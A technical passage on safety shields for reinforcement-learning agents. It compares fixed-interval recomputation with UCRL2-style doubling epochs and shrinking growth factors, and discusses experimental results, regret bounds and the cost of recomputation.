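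The program has to decide what to assume about an action the agent has never tried in a given state. During training, it can model the action as a loop that leaves the agent where it is, so the shield permits the action and the agent can find out what it does. For the final shield, the program can instead assume that the action leads to an unsafe state the agent can't leave, so the shield blocks it.

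The harmless loop assumed for an untried action can also affect the safety estimates of other actions. If the backward computation treats the loop like any other transition, the agent can apparently stay safe forever by repeating the untried action. Any safe state with an untried action then gets a safety probability of 1, so actions that lead there may look safer than they are. These errors remain until the agent has tried every action in the state and the program has recomputed the shield, so a longer interval between recomputations prolongs them.

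In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), Waga, Castellano and colleagues also learn the states and treat untried actions as safe. Their program starts with a tree of all the sequences seen so far and merges branches that appear to behave alike. An accident in one situation can then lead the shield to block similar actions elsewhere before the agent has tried them. If the program merges branches too readily, the shield also blocks harmless actions, so the program merges two branches only if they share a long enough sequence.

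They rebuild the shield "continuously" during training but do not state the interval in steps or episodes. In seven tasks, with 30 runs each, the shielded agents had fewer undesired episodes than unshielded ones. The average fell from 8,723 to 38 in a taxi task and from 1,884 to 177 in a water-tank task, but only from 6,996 to 5,623 in a gridworld with a second, randomly moving robot. In that gridworld and in a sidewalk-navigation task, the shielded agents ended with the lowest rewards. The researchers suspect that merging blocked some useful exploration.

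Rebuilding the shield raised total running time from about 3 minutes to 76 in the gridworld and from 14 minutes to 168 in a driving task. Without knowing the interval, readers cannot tell from these totals whether each rebuild was slow or the program rebuilt too often.

A rebuild may also take longer as training goes on, because the tree gains branches whenever the agent produces a new sequence. Similarly, raising the caps in the traffic model from 3, 3, 3 and 3 to 8, 7, 11 and 4 increases the number of states from 512 to 8,640. A fixed interval sets the number of computations, but the time each one takes can still grow.

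None of this guarantees safety during the early rounds. Waga and colleagues prove that their shield enforces the safety requirement once there has been enough exploration for the learned model to cover all the system's behaviour. Heck and colleagues note that combining their method with shields from learned models could give provable safety if the models had formal accuracy guarantees.

### Five intervals in five environments

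Brorholt and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how long the interval should be. They trained agents with u set to 250, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 episodes, and repeated each setting 100 times. All the agents had a robust shield with a risk limit of 5% over the next 100 steps. The five environments were:

- **Aircraft** (1,665 states): a plane must keep its vertical distance from another plane, which changes altitude at random.
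- **Antlion** (400 states): an ant must walk around a predator to reach a goal, and is more likely to slip towards the predator when it is close.
- **Sinkholes** (400 states): the agent can choose among several goals with different rewards, but may slip into holes on the way.
- **Crossroads** (202 states): the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding, riskier one, and then follows it for 100 steps.
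- **Gravity** (2,000 states): the agent earns rewards at a series of checkpoints near a gravity well, which may pull it in. Later checkpoints are riskier, and the agent can leave early through either of two exits.

The table gives the average reward of the final policy, followed by the probability that it produces an unsafe episode.

| Environment | u = 250 | u = 500 | u = 1,000 | u = 1,500 | u = 2,000 |
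|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94; 12.9% | 14.99; 10.5% | 14.89; 8.3% | 14.81; 7.8% | 14.72; 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74; 9.7% | −10.46; 11.0% | 5.27; 4.5% | 6.17; 3.7% | 6.06; 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71; 5.4% | 84.78; 4.1% | 57.05; 3.6% | 54.40; 3.6% | 57.93; 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 5.12; 0.0% | 5.12; 0.0% | 5.12; 0.0% | 5.12; 0.0% | 5.12; 0.0% |
| Gravity | −2.32; 0.0% | 2.95; 1.9% | 8.27; 3.9% | 11.02; 3.5% | 12.92; 8.2% |

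Brorholt and colleagues conclude that the interval can matter a great deal but no single value is best in every environment. An interval of 500 episodes gave the highest reward in sinkholes and nearly the lowest in antlion. Their default of 1,000 has no special advantage. With 1,500, the final policies were at least as safe in all five environments and earned more reward in antlion and gravity, though slightly less in aircraft and sinkholes. The table has no measure of spread between runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

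Frequent recomputation often did worse, which is surprising because it gives the agent a more up-to-date shield. The researchers do not explain the pattern in each environment, so the explanations below are inferences unless attributed to the researchers.

A likely reason is that u also sets how long the agent acts under the first shield, which is computed from no data. Almost every action exceeds that shield's risk limit, so the shield falls back to permitting any action whose worst-case safety is within 0.01 of the best available. Over 100 steps, many of the worst-case safety values may be close to zero and so within 0.01 of each other. The fallback would then permit most actions, and the agent would explore almost freely until the first update. This period lasts eight times as long with u = 2,000 as with u = 250.

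**Gravity** fits this explanation well. Each step carries a small penalty, so the average reward of −2.32 at u = 250 suggests that most agents left after collecting few or no checkpoint rewards. The first shield based on data probably blocked the area near the well because it was computed before the agents had learned much about that area. If so, the zero risk at u = 250 comes from avoiding the task. A shield computed from the true probabilities led to a reward of 19.86 with 4.5% unsafe episodes. Even the agents with u = 2,000 earned much less than that, at a higher risk.

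In **antlion**, the reward rises from −10.46 at u = 500 to 5.27 at u = 1,000, and the risk falls by more than half. The agents may need between 500 and 1,000 episodes of fairly free exploration to find a way around the predator. If a stricter shield is imposed earlier, many of them may never reach the goal. It is unclear from the averages whether every run improved or whether more runs simply succeeded.

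In **aircraft**, longer intervals made the final policy safer but slightly reduced its reward. Brorholt and colleagues found that the shield here tends to keep the agent on the first route it learns. An early update would make this worse by committing the agent to a route after only 250 episodes. The shield mostly used the fallback, which may be why the risk exceeds 5% at every interval.

In **Sinkholes**, by contrast, the two shortest intervals gave much higher rewards, with somewhat more risk. Brorholt and colleagues note that the goals are far apart, so the results depend strongly on exploration. Changing the shield early may divert agents from the first goal they find to one with a higher reward, but the experiments do not test this. Still, the result shows that longer free exploration at the start is not always better.

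In **crossroads**, the interval made no difference. If the safe road cannot lead to an unsafe state, this is already clear from the graph of possible transitions, so the first shield can be correct without any data. The horizon mattered much more. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, agents took the riskier road and 40.1% of their episodes were unsafe.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the time the agent has to adapt to its final shield depends on the interval. In a run of 10,000 episodes, the length used to map the ants' exploration, the last update comes at episode 9,750 with u = 250, which leaves 250 episodes to adapt, and at episode 8,000 with u = 2,000, which leaves 2,000. Some of the poor results at short intervals may come from testing the agent too soon after its shield changed. A fairer comparison would fix the episodes of the first and last updates and vary only the number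 of updates in between.

The percentages also describe only the finished policy. Brorholt and colleagues counted accidents during training with the default interval, and in most environments the number was close to that under a shield computed from the true probabilities. They did not report how this number changes with u. Accidents during training would matter more for a robot learning in the real world, and an interval that produces a safe final policy could still allow many of them.

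### What happens after an update

With the default interval, reward dropped temporarily after the first update, at episode 1,000, in antlion, sinkholes and gravity. Brorholt and colleagues expected this drop because the first update usually changes the shield the most.

The recovery takes time because the agent uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state. An estimate from before the update may include rewards that the agent could reach only through actions the new shield blocks. With the learning rate of 0.1 used here, the agent corrects a tenth of the remaining error each time it takes the action in that state. If it counts only permitted actions when it updates its estimates, it must take the action 22 times to remove 90% of the error, even when the values of the next states are already correct. For an action that the agent takes once in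 50 episodes, this would need 1,100 episodes, more than the default interval. The next update may therefore arrive before the agent has adjusted to the last one.

An update also needs new data on the actions that the old shield blocked, and only the random actions that the agent takes on 5% of its steps can provide them. Limiting these random actions to permitted ones kept the agents from finding better routes in two environments, antlion and gravity. In others, the first acceptable route was already good enough.

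Even with unrestricted random actions, evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose the agent passes through a state once per episode, has four actions there, and the shield blocks one of them. The agent tries the blocked action on average 12.5 times in 1,000 episodes. In the earlier example, an action with an observed risk of 12% and a limit of 20% needed 770 visits with Hoeffding intervals. At this rate, that would take more than 60,000 episodes.

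The researchers' default intervals narrow much faster. They treat the starting interval as if it were worth ten observations, so the upper bound on the probability of a bad outcome after N visits is

(10 · U + number of bad outcomes) / (10 + N),

where U is the starting upper bound. With U close to 1, an action with an observed risk of 12% meets the 20% limit after 100 visits, or about 8,000 episodes. This speed comes at the price of the statistical guarantee. A program with u = 250 would recompute the shield 32 times before permitting the action, and one with u = 2,000 only four times, but both would permit it at episode 8,000.

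Extra exploration would therefore help more here than more frequent updates. Brorholt and colleagues suggest that the agent favor rarely tried actions when it chooses at random. They also suggest starting with an optimistic shield and gradually making it stricter.

### Where even spacing works and where it fails

A fixed interval makes the total computation time easy to predict. The number of computations is the length of training divided by the interval u, rounded up. Each takes roughly the same time if the model's size does not change. If one takes a minute, 10,000 episodes with u = 1,000 need ten minutes of computation, whatever the agent does. The rule also needs no statistical test that could raise a false alarm or miss a change.

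Another advantage of counting in episodes is that the shield changes only at a reset. A shield may permit a risky step because it also permits a safe way out afterwards. If a new shield takes over after the risky step, it may block the way out and leave the agent with only the fallback. Systems such as traffic lights run without resets, so they have no natural moment for the change.

The main weakness of fixed intervals is that each interval adds less information as data accumulates. If the agent visits an action at a steady rate, its Hoeffding margin narrows by 29% between episodes 1,000 and 2,000, by 5% between episodes 9,000 and 10,000, and by less than 2% between episodes 29,000 and 30,000.

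Brorholt and colleagues measured the same decline. The average error in their estimated transition probabilities fell most at the first update and changed little afterwards. This average weights every state and action equally, so it can hide improvements along the routes the agent uses most. But the shields became usable early: outside the aircraft environment, most of them rarely needed the fallback after one or two updates. The later computations took as much computing as the early ones and usually changed less.

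The same interval can be too long at the start of training. The agent spends its first u episodes under a shield that does not distinguish dangerous actions from untried ones, even if a few dozen episodes would have been enough to find the worst dangers. Shortening u throughout training takes a lot more computation, and the antlion and gravity results suggest that it can also end exploration too soon.

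An evenly spaced schedule can also be too slow later on. Suppose the agent has tried a certain action ten times by episode 9,000, then discovers a new route and takes that action 500 times in the next 100 episodes. With u = 1,000, the shield's risk estimate for the action is still based on only the first ten tries until episode 10,000.

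## Recomputing when visit counts double, as in UCRL2

A program that recomputes whenever a visit count doubles would respond much sooner to the new route in the last example. At five tries per episode, the count would rise from ten to twenty after two episodes, and the program would compute a new shield. It would recompute again at 40, 80, 160 and 320 tries, all within 62 episodes.

This doubling rule comes from UCRL2, which Jaksch and colleagues designed to earn as much reward as possible while learning. UCRL2 has no safety requirement, and it recomputes a policy rather than a shield, so not all of its guarantees apply to shields.

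### How UCRL2 works

UCRL2 starts with the number of states S and the number of actions A, but without the rewards or the transition probabilities. It runs without resets and repeats four steps:

1. It estimates the average reward and the next-state probabilities of every state-action pair from all the data so far.
2. It forms the set of plausible models, which contains every MDP whose rewards and probabilities lie within a confidence margin of the estimates.
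3. It looks for the plausible model that allows the highest long-run average reward, and for a policy that nearly achieves this reward in that model.
4. It follows the policy unchanged until the epoch ends.

The third step resembles the computation of an optimistic shield, with reward in place of safety. Suppose an action has estimated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for its best, middle and worst next states, and the margin allows a total difference of 0.2. The algorithm moves half of that difference, 0.1, from the worst state to the best, which gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It does this for every state-action pair in every round of the backward computation.

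Dai and Walter explain in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) why it helps to assume the best about uncertain actions. The agent loses nothing if the assumption is right. If it is wrong, the agent takes the overrated actions, collects data on them, and soon learns to avoid them.

The rule for ending an epoch uses two counts. N(s,a) is the number of visits to a pair before the current epoch, and v(s,a) is the number within it. The epoch ends when the agent reaches a state s where its policy picks an action a with

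v(s,a) = max{1, N(s,a)}.

If the agent had taken an action 40 times before the epoch, it can take that action up to 40 more times during the epoch, which ends when the agent is about to take it again. Without the 1 in the formula, actions with no earlier visits would have a quota of zero, and the epoch would end before the agent could try them. The check takes one comparison per step, because only the count for the current state and action matters.

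### How many epochs there are and how old the data gets

The number of epochs grows only logarithmically with the number of steps T. Jaksch and colleagues prove this by counting:

1. Whenever a pair with earlier visits ends an epoch, its total count has doubled since the epoch began. A pair that has done this K times therefore has at least 2^K visits.
2. A pair with no earlier visits can end an epoch only once, so at most SA epochs end this way.
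3. All the visit counts add up to T. The number of doublings is largest when every pair has the same share, T/(SA), because each further doubling of one pair takes twice as many visits as the one before.
4. Each pair then doubles about log₂(T/(SA)) times. Three more epochs per pair are enough to cover the first visits, the rounding and the unfinished last epoch.

For T ≥ SA, the number of epochs is therefore at most

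SA · log₂(8T/(SA)),

where the factor of 8 accounts for the three extra epochs, since log₂ 8 = 3.

The rule also limits how far the intervals in use lag behind the data. During an epoch, a pair's visit count can at most double, except that an untried pair may receive one visit. Hoeffding margins are inversely proportional to the square root of the visit count, so the margin in use is at most √2 times the margin that the current data would give, or about 41% wider. This holds for every pair, because the epoch ends for all of them when any one is about to exceed its limit.

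For a shield, this means that it permits an action after at most about twice as many visits as it would if it were recomputed after every visit. In the earlier example, a robust shield with a 20% limit can permit an action with an observed risk of 12% after 770 visits. Under the doubling rule, the shield permits it after at most 1,538 visits, provided that the agent keeps taking the action and the observed risk stays the same. The worst case occurs when the last shield used 769 visits, because the epoch can then add another 769.

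The √2 bound applies to the width of each interval, not to the shield's decisions. The backward computation combines many intervals over the whole horizon, and a tiny change can switch an action near the limit from blocked to permitted. Two shields can therefore differ in many states even when no interval's width differs by more than 41%.

### Why late updates cost UCRL2 so little

UCRL2 guarantees a bound on regret, the reward the agent loses by not following the best policy. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the predicted reward under the most favourable model is at least the best policy's actual reward, apart from a small computing tolerance. Regret is then at most the difference between the predicted and actual reward of the agent's own policy, up to the same tolerance.

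This difference comes from the margins of the pairs that the agent visits. Each visit to a pair adds a loss of at most roughly 1/√N, where N is the count at the start of the epoch, multiplied by factors that are the same for all pairs. To bound the loss over all epochs, Jaksch and colleagues add up v/√N for each pair, using 1 in place of N when the pair has no earlier visits. They show that

the sum of v/√N over all epochs ≤ (√2 + 1) · √(total visits to the pair).

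The proof adds one epoch at a time. Suppose the bound holds after Z visits, and the next epoch adds z more. The sum is then at most (√2 + 1)√Z + z/√Z, and the square of this is

(√2 + 1)²Z + 2(√2 + 1)z + z²/Z.

The doubling rule ensures z ≤ Z, so the last term is at most z. Since 2(√2 + 1) + 1 equals (√2 + 1)², the whole expression is at most (√2 + 1)²(Z + z), so the bound also holds after the new epoch.

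If the algorithm updated its estimates after every visit, the same sum would be about 2√N for a pair with N visits. Late updates therefore raise this part of the bound by at most about 21% (2.41/2 ≈ 1.21). For a pair with 1,024 visits, the sum is about 76 if every epoch ends exactly when the pair's visit count doubles, compared with 64 if the algorithm updates after every visit.

Adding up the losses over all pairs gives the full result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is at most

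34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ)).

The diameter D is the average number of steps the quickest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest. The bound on regret grows roughly with √T, so the average loss per step tends to zero. The bound is very loose in practice. With 400 states, four actions, a diameter of 20 and δ = 10%, it falls below the trivial limit of losing the maximum reward at every step only after nearly ten trillion steps.

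The proof also gives a reason not to change policies too often. Each change can add up to D to the regret, because the old policy may have left the agent in a state from which it needs that many steps to reach a good one. The bound therefore includes a term equal to D times the number of epochs. With doubling, this term stays small in the long run, but if the policy changed at every step, it would be D·T and the bound would be useless.

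An algorithm can have low total regret and still perform poorly for long periods. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that with UCRL2's rule, the reward lost while the agent explores grows linearly with time, the worst possible rate.

### Which guarantees carry over to shields

*Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) divides UCRL2 into three components: the doubling epochs, the set of plausible models, and the search for the best policy among them. A shield can use the doubling epochs without the other two components. The epoch bound and the √2 bound still apply, because both follow from counting alone, however the agent chooses its actions.

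UCRL2's regret bound does not hold under a robust shield. Its proof relies on the predicted reward under the most favourable model being at least the best possible reward. Under a robust shield, the best permitted policy may earn much less than that, because the shield blocks actions with wide intervals. The agent never visits the blocked state-action pairs, so they add nothing to the sum of v/√N, which can be small while the agent loses a lot of reward.

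In the earlier example, the shield lowered the best available reward from 10 to 6 per episode. Over 10,000 episodes, the loss would reach 40,000, even if the agent's estimates for the permitted route were nearly perfect. If the blocked action has 500 visits, it would need another 500 to end an epoch, but an agent that obeys the shield never takes that action.

A blocked action's count still rises when random moves bypass the shield, but slowly. At the rate calculated earlier for Brorholt and colleagues' setup, 12.5 tries per 1,000 episodes, the count takes 8,000 episodes to double from 100 to 200.

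UCRL2's bound also requires a finite diameter, meaning the agent can recover from any mistake in a limited time on average. If a crashed drone stays crashed, the diameter is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Resets make the diameter finite because the drone can get back to every state, but the bound then counts a crash only as lost time.

An optimistic shield lets the agent collect data on uncertain actions again, but an ordinary learning agent may still ignore those actions, and their visit counts then stall as well. UCRL2 also assumes high rewards for uncertain actions, which gives the agent a reason to try them.

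If the agent tries the uncertain actions, it will have accidents. The optimistic shield in the earlier example needed about 500 visits and 150 failures to block a dangerous action, and doubling can raise this to nearly 1,000 visits and 300 failures. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) explains that no schedule can prevent every accident, because an agent that knows neither the transition probabilities nor the safety costs can't explore without violations unless the designer makes further assumptions. The paper's algorithm limits the number of episodes with serious violations, so most episodes are approximately safe.

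The doubling rule also reacts slowly if the environment changes. In the earlier drone example, the drone makes 10,000 flights before the wind changes, so the count for that flight doesn't double and end the epoch until after another 10,000. About 3,000 of those would hit the wall. Another count may double sooner and trigger an earlier recomputation.

### How many recomputations to expect

The doubling rule saves a lot of computation over recomputing at every step, but not over recomputing at a typical fixed interval. The table compares schedules for an environment with 400 states and four actions, over 10,000 episodes of 100 steps each. The figures for doubling are upper bounds.

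| Schedule | Number of recomputations |
|---|---|
| After every step | 1,000,000 |
| Doubling, checked at every step | at most 19,700 |
| Doubling, checked only between episodes | at most 10,000 |
| Doubling, counting only 200 safety-relevant pairs | at most 2,600 |
| The same, with a minimum of 128 new visits | at most 800 |
| Every 1,000 episodes | 10 |

If one recomputation takes a minute, 19,700 of them take nearly two weeks, while ten take ten minutes. This difference doesn't matter to UCRL2's proof, which only requires the number of epochs to grow slowly in the long run.

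The bound of 19,700 assumes that the agent visits all 1,600 pairs equally often, but that their counts double at different times. If all the counts doubled together, eleven epochs would be enough. The number of epochs for a real agent falls between these two figures. Actions on its usual route have similar counts, which tend to double at about the same time. The counts for rarely taken actions double at scattered times, and each can trigger a recomputation after a few new observations.

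**Checking between episodes.** The program can wait until an episode ends to replace the shield, so that the rules don't change partway through. The margin can then exceed the √2 bound, because the agent may take an action many more times before the episode ends. In a 100-step episode, a state-action pair that started the epoch with 1,000 visits can reach 2,099, which makes the margin in use at most 45% too wide. A pair that started with ten visits can reach 119, and its margin can be almost three and a half times as wide as necessary. The delay matters most for rarely tried actions, but it never lasts longer than one episode.

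**Counting only safety-relevant pairs.** UCRL2 counts every pair because any of them could affect the reward. For a shield, the program can ignore pairs whose probabilities cannot change the result:

- An action with only one possible next state has no probability to learn.
- If no unsafe state is within reach during the next h steps, every action is safe whatever the probabilities are.
- If every course of action leads to an unsafe state within the horizon, better estimates cannot make the agent safer.

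The program can find these cases from the graph of possible transitions before it has any data. Suilen and colleagues use a similar analysis to save samples, ending a run as soon as it reaches a state from which the agent is certain to reach the target or certain to miss it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that a shield only needs the probabilities relevant to safety.

In the table, 200 pairs are relevant to safety, as would be the case if only 50 of the 400 cells were close enough to a hazard. If the agent spends a fifth of its steps in those cells, the bound becomes 200 · log₂(8 · 200,000/200), or about 2,600. Pairs that the agent never visits trigger no recomputations either. *Optimal Network Control in Partially-Controllable Networks* (2019) proves a similar bound for a doubling algorithm by summing only over pairs with at least one visit.

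The √2 bound still holds for the pairs that can affect the shield. Counts for the ignored pairs may more than double during an epoch, but narrowing their intervals would not change the shield.

The rule treats an increase from one visit to two like an increase from 1,000 to 2,000. With the error chance of 0.0001 used earlier, Hoeffding's margin is still more than 100 percentage points after four visits, so the first four visits give a robust shield no information about that pair. Recomputations at one, two and four visits can nevertheless account for about a quarter of the 19,700, and requiring a large enough minimum number of visits would avoid them.

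If an action can lead directly to an unsafe state and the limit is 20%, a robust shield with Hoeffding intervals cannot permit the action before it has 124 visits, even if none of them led to an unsafe state. The program can therefore replace the 1 in max{1, N(s,a)} with 128, so that a pair can end an epoch only after at least 128 new visits. If the 200 relevant pairs average 1,000 visits each, this limits recomputations to about 800.

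Such a minimum suits robust shields better than point-estimate shields. A single visit can change which actions a point-estimate shield permits, and the shield may be permitting a dangerous action because of an unlucky sample of ten visits. Waiting for another 128 visits before recomputing would then cause avoidable accidents.

### Doubling with a safe baseline

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* combines doubling epochs with a limit on how badly the agent may perform while it learns. The agent sometimes falls back on a known baseline policy, and at every step the expected total reward of the policies used so far must be at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned. With α = 0.1, the agent may fall up to 10% behind the baseline.

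The algorithm, called conservative UCRL2, computes UCRL2's optimistic policy at the start of each epoch and evaluates it under the least favourable plausible model. If the result, together with the rewards from earlier epochs, meets the requirement, the agent follows the new policy. Otherwise it follows the baseline for the whole epoch.

The doubling rule is a problem here because an epoch's length depends on what the agent does in it, so the algorithm can't estimate in advance how much reward a poor policy might lose before it is replaced. The algorithm therefore also ends an epoch once it is one step longer than the epoch before. The regret bound stays the same up to a constant factor, but the number of epochs rises. Since the length can grow by only one step at a time, a million steps take at least about 1,400 epochs.

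A shield does not need this cap because it checks the risk of each action over a fixed horizon h, which does not depend on how long the shield will stay in use.

The researchers tested the algorithm on a stock-keeping problem in which a manager orders goods each month to meet random demand. The best policy earns an average of 0.603 per step, and the baseline earns 0.565. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, conservative UCRL2 always met the requirement. Ordinary UCRL2 violated it during a significant part of the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small. The conservative version learned more slowly because it had to follow the baseline at first, but the delay was shorter when α was larger.

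The algorithm also learns from the data it collects under the baseline, and the time it spends on the baseline grows only about as fast as the square root of the total time. This result requires an ergodic MDP, one in which every policy eventually reaches every state. An environment where the agent can get stuck after an accident isn't ergodic.

The requirement is also weaker than a shield's, because good performance early on can offset bad performance later. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) points out that a limit on cumulative reward cannot protect each episode, and instead requires the expected reward of every episode to stay above a threshold. If accidents were limited only by a cumulative total, a drone could fly safely for a month and then have all its permitted accidents in one day.

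Work on constrained MDPs treats safety costs separately from rewards. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) measures one regret for the reward and one for each cost, and shows how to reduce the regret for some costs by accepting more regret for the reward or other costs. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (Chen, Jain and Luo, 2022) gives an algorithm for ergodic MDPs. Its reward regret grows roughly as √T, while its total constraint violation stays below a constant. This bound still allows some violations during learning, and the constraints limit average costs, not the risk of each action.

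### Doubling in interval-MDP learning

Suilen and colleagues' work on interval MDPs uses the doubling rule in the way closest to shielding. Their program computes a robust policy, which maximizes the probability of reaching a target, or optimizes an expected reward, under the worst transition probabilities the intervals allow. A user can stop the learning at any time and take the latest robust policy.

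The program collects data with a separate, optimistic policy, so actions with wide intervals still receive visits. It checks the visit counts only between runs, and when one has doubled, it updates the intervals and recomputes both policies. This avoids the stalled counts of a robust shield, because pessimism affects the final policy but not the exploration. The method assumes that the agent can explore where accidents do no harm, such as in a simulator. A shield that has to protect the agent during learning cannot separate exploration from the pessimistic policy.

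The researchers compared four ways of estimating the model in six small environments: their own updating rule, Hoeffding intervals, point estimates, and intervals based on UCRL2's formula. They changed UCRL2 to produce robust policies so they could compare it with the others. Their own rule found an optimal policy first in every environment, and UCRL2 was the slowest.

In one task, the agent has to move along a chain of 30 states and sometimes falls back to the start. With the paper's own rule and with the Hoeffding intervals, the agent made a bad choice early on but found the best policy within about 100 runs. With UCRL2, it needed more than 100,000. All four methods used the same exploration scheme, so the schedule cannot explain the difference.

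The width of the intervals explains much of the gap. With the 30 states, three actions and 1% error rate used in the experiments, UCRL2's formula gives a margin above 100 percentage points until a state-action pair has about 7,500 visits, if the agent has taken 100,000 steps by then. The Hoeffding margin falls below 100 points after six visits. With intervals as wide as UCRL2's, recomputing the policy at every doubling can achieve nothing for the first twelve doublings.

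No published shield appears to use the doubling rule. Brorholt and colleagues name the timing of recomputation as a challenge in adaptive shielding. They base their interval estimators on those of Suilen and colleagues but do not adopt the doubling rule.

The printed pseudocode for Suilen and colleagues' program also needs a correction before it is adapted for a shield. It checks whether a pair has at least as many visits within the epoch as before it, but omits UCRL2's minimum of one for the earlier count. If the agent has never visited a pair, both counts are zero and the test succeeds immediately. A robust shield may keep some pairs unvisited throughout training, and the program would then recompute the shield before every episode.

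## Recomputing more or less often than doubling

UCRL2's proof does not require counts to double. A program can instead end an epoch when the visits to some state-action pair during the epoch reach f times its visits before the epoch. The pair's total count has then increased by a growth factor of 1 + f, so doubling is the case f = 1.

Apart from rounding, no count can exceed (1 + f) times its starting value during an epoch, so the Hoeffding margin in use is at most √(1 + f) times the margin the current data would give. A pair with N visits can end at most about log N / log(1 + f) epochs, because its count grows by a factor of at least 1 + f in each epoch it ends.

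The growth factor also changes the sum of v/√N in UCRL2's regret bound. An epoch that takes a pair from N to (1 + f)N visits adds f√N to this sum, whereas updating after every visit would add about 2√N(√(1 + f) − 1). Late updates therefore raise the sum by a factor of (1 + √(1 + f))/2, the ratio of these two amounts.

The last column of the table uses the earlier action with an observed risk of 12%, which a robust shield with a 20% limit could permit after 770 visits.

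| f | Growth factor | Excess width of the margin in use | Recomputations per pair in 1,000 visits | Increase in the regret sum | Latest visit at which the shield permits the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | up to 100% | 5 | 50% | 3,076 |
| 1 | 2 | up to 41% | 10 | 21% | 1,538 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | up to 22% | 17 | 11% | 1,154 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | up to 5% | 73 | 2% | 846 |

Recomputing the shield each time a pair's visit count grows by a factor of 1.1, instead of 2, takes about seven times as many recomputations. With 200 safety-relevant pairs and 1,000 visits to each, the limit is about 14,500 recomputations, or ten days of computing at a minute each. If a pair's action can lead directly to an unsafe state, not recomputing for that pair until it reaches the minimum of 124 visits calculated earlier cuts its share of the limit from 73 recomputations to about 22.

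### Why doubling prolongs bad epochs

These figures describe averages and worst-case widths, but not how long an agent may keep following a bad policy late in learning. Victor Boone and Bruno Gaujal study this in *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*.

An optimistic learner usually never stops exploring. From time to time it drops an optimal policy for one that uses an inferior action, because the action's optimistic estimate has become the highest. The regret of exploration is the expected loss over the T steps after such a switch, taken at its worst in the long run:

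RegExp(T) = limsup Reg(tᵢ, tᵢ + T) as i → ∞,

where tᵢ is the step at which the i-th exploratory epoch begins.

Suppose an agent has one state and two actions, and switches to the worse action after having tried it 64 times. Under the doubling rule, the agent must take this action another 64 times before the program recomputes the policy, even if the first five tries show that the switch was a mistake. The next bad epoch lasts 128 steps and the one after that 256. These epochs come further and further apart, so total regret stays low. But for any T, the bad epochs eventually last longer than T steps, and the loss over T steps within such an epoch is proportional to T.

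A smaller constant growth factor only postpones the problem. At 1.1, an action with 10,000 visits still gets another 1,000 before the epoch ends. Boone and Gaujal prove linear regret of exploration whenever the number of new visits needed to end an epoch grows without limit as the visit count grows. The theorem covers learners whose average regret tends to zero, in environments where every policy keeps returning to every state, and requires that a policy's action probabilities do not shrink towards zero.

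### A growth factor that shrinks over time

Their remedy is to let f decrease as training goes on. An epoch that began at step t₀ ends when the agent reaches a state s where its policy picks an action a with

N(s,a) > (1 + f(t₀)) · max{1, N₀(s,a)},

where N₀ is the count at the start of the epoch and N the current count. In their experiments, f(t) is about √(log t / t), which is 0.0037 at step 1,000,000. An epoch that starts then allows one new visit to a pair with 100 visits and about 1,100 to a pair with 300,000. Doubling would allow 100 and 300,000.

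This works because inferior actions receive few visits. Under the paper's assumptions, their counts grow at most in proportion to log t, while the counts of pairs on optimal routes grow in proportion to t. If f(t) shrinks faster than 1/log t, then f(t) times an inferior action's count tends to zero, so late in learning the program recomputes the policy after a single visit to such an action.

A few visits can also be enough to change the estimate. For a simple reward with standard deviation σ, the optimistic estimate at step t after n visits is the observed average plus σ√(log t / n). At step 1,000,000, if an action already had 20 visits, ten more reduce this bonus from 0.83σ to 0.68σ. If it already had 300,000 visits, ten more hardly change the bonus, and random fluctuations in the average matter more.

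The main theorem applies to KLUCRL, a relative of UCRL2 with tighter confidence regions, and has three parts:

- **Worst-case regret:** if f(t) shrinks no faster than 1/√t, the bound stays at the order of DS√(AT log T), as with doubling.
- **Regret in a fixed environment:** for any positive f, it grows at most as log T · log log T, slightly faster than the log T of doubling.
- **Regret of exploration:** if f(t) shrinks faster than 1/log t, it grows only as log T.

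The choice √(log t / t) meets both conditions on f. The lower limit of 1/√t is there because every policy change can cost up to the diameter D in regret. For P state-action pairs, the number of epochs is at most about

P · log(2T/P) / log(1 + f(T)).

With f(t) = 1/√t, this grows roughly as √T, which is also how the rest of the regret bound grows, apart from logarithmic factors.

For ten pairs and a million steps, the formula allows about 33,000 epochs with f(t) = √(log t / t), compared with about 200 for doubling. For the 1,600 pairs in the earlier example, it allows more than a million epochs, so it does not rule out recomputing the shield at every step.

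The second and third parts of the theorem need further assumptions. Small changes in the rewards must not change which actions are optimal, and the environment must be one in which every good learner keeps exploring. The learner must also know which states can follow each action, unless every action can lead to every state. Shielding methods often assume this knowledge already. If the agent can crash permanently, no part of the theorem gives a guarantee, and neither does UCRL2's bound.

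The guarantees are asymptotic, but the experiments show a benefit in runs of moderate length. They tested KLUCRL, UCRL2 and a variant called UCRL2B on a random environment with five states and two actions. Over 256 runs, all three algorithms had lower average regret with the shrinking factor, and single runs had much shorter periods of bad play. Some long periods remained, which the theorem allows because it limits only the average loss.

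They also estimated the regret of exploration on RiverSwim, a standard test in which an agent has to swim against a current. Their estimate, from a three-state version run for a million steps, was the worst average loss after any exploratory switch from step 100,000 on. This loss again grew linearly with T under doubling and more slowly under the shrinking factor for all three algorithms.

### Late mistakes in a shield

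Boone and Gaujal study policies without safety limits, so applying their results to shields is inference. The closest parallel to a bad exploratory epoch is a shield that wrongly permits a dangerous action late in learning.

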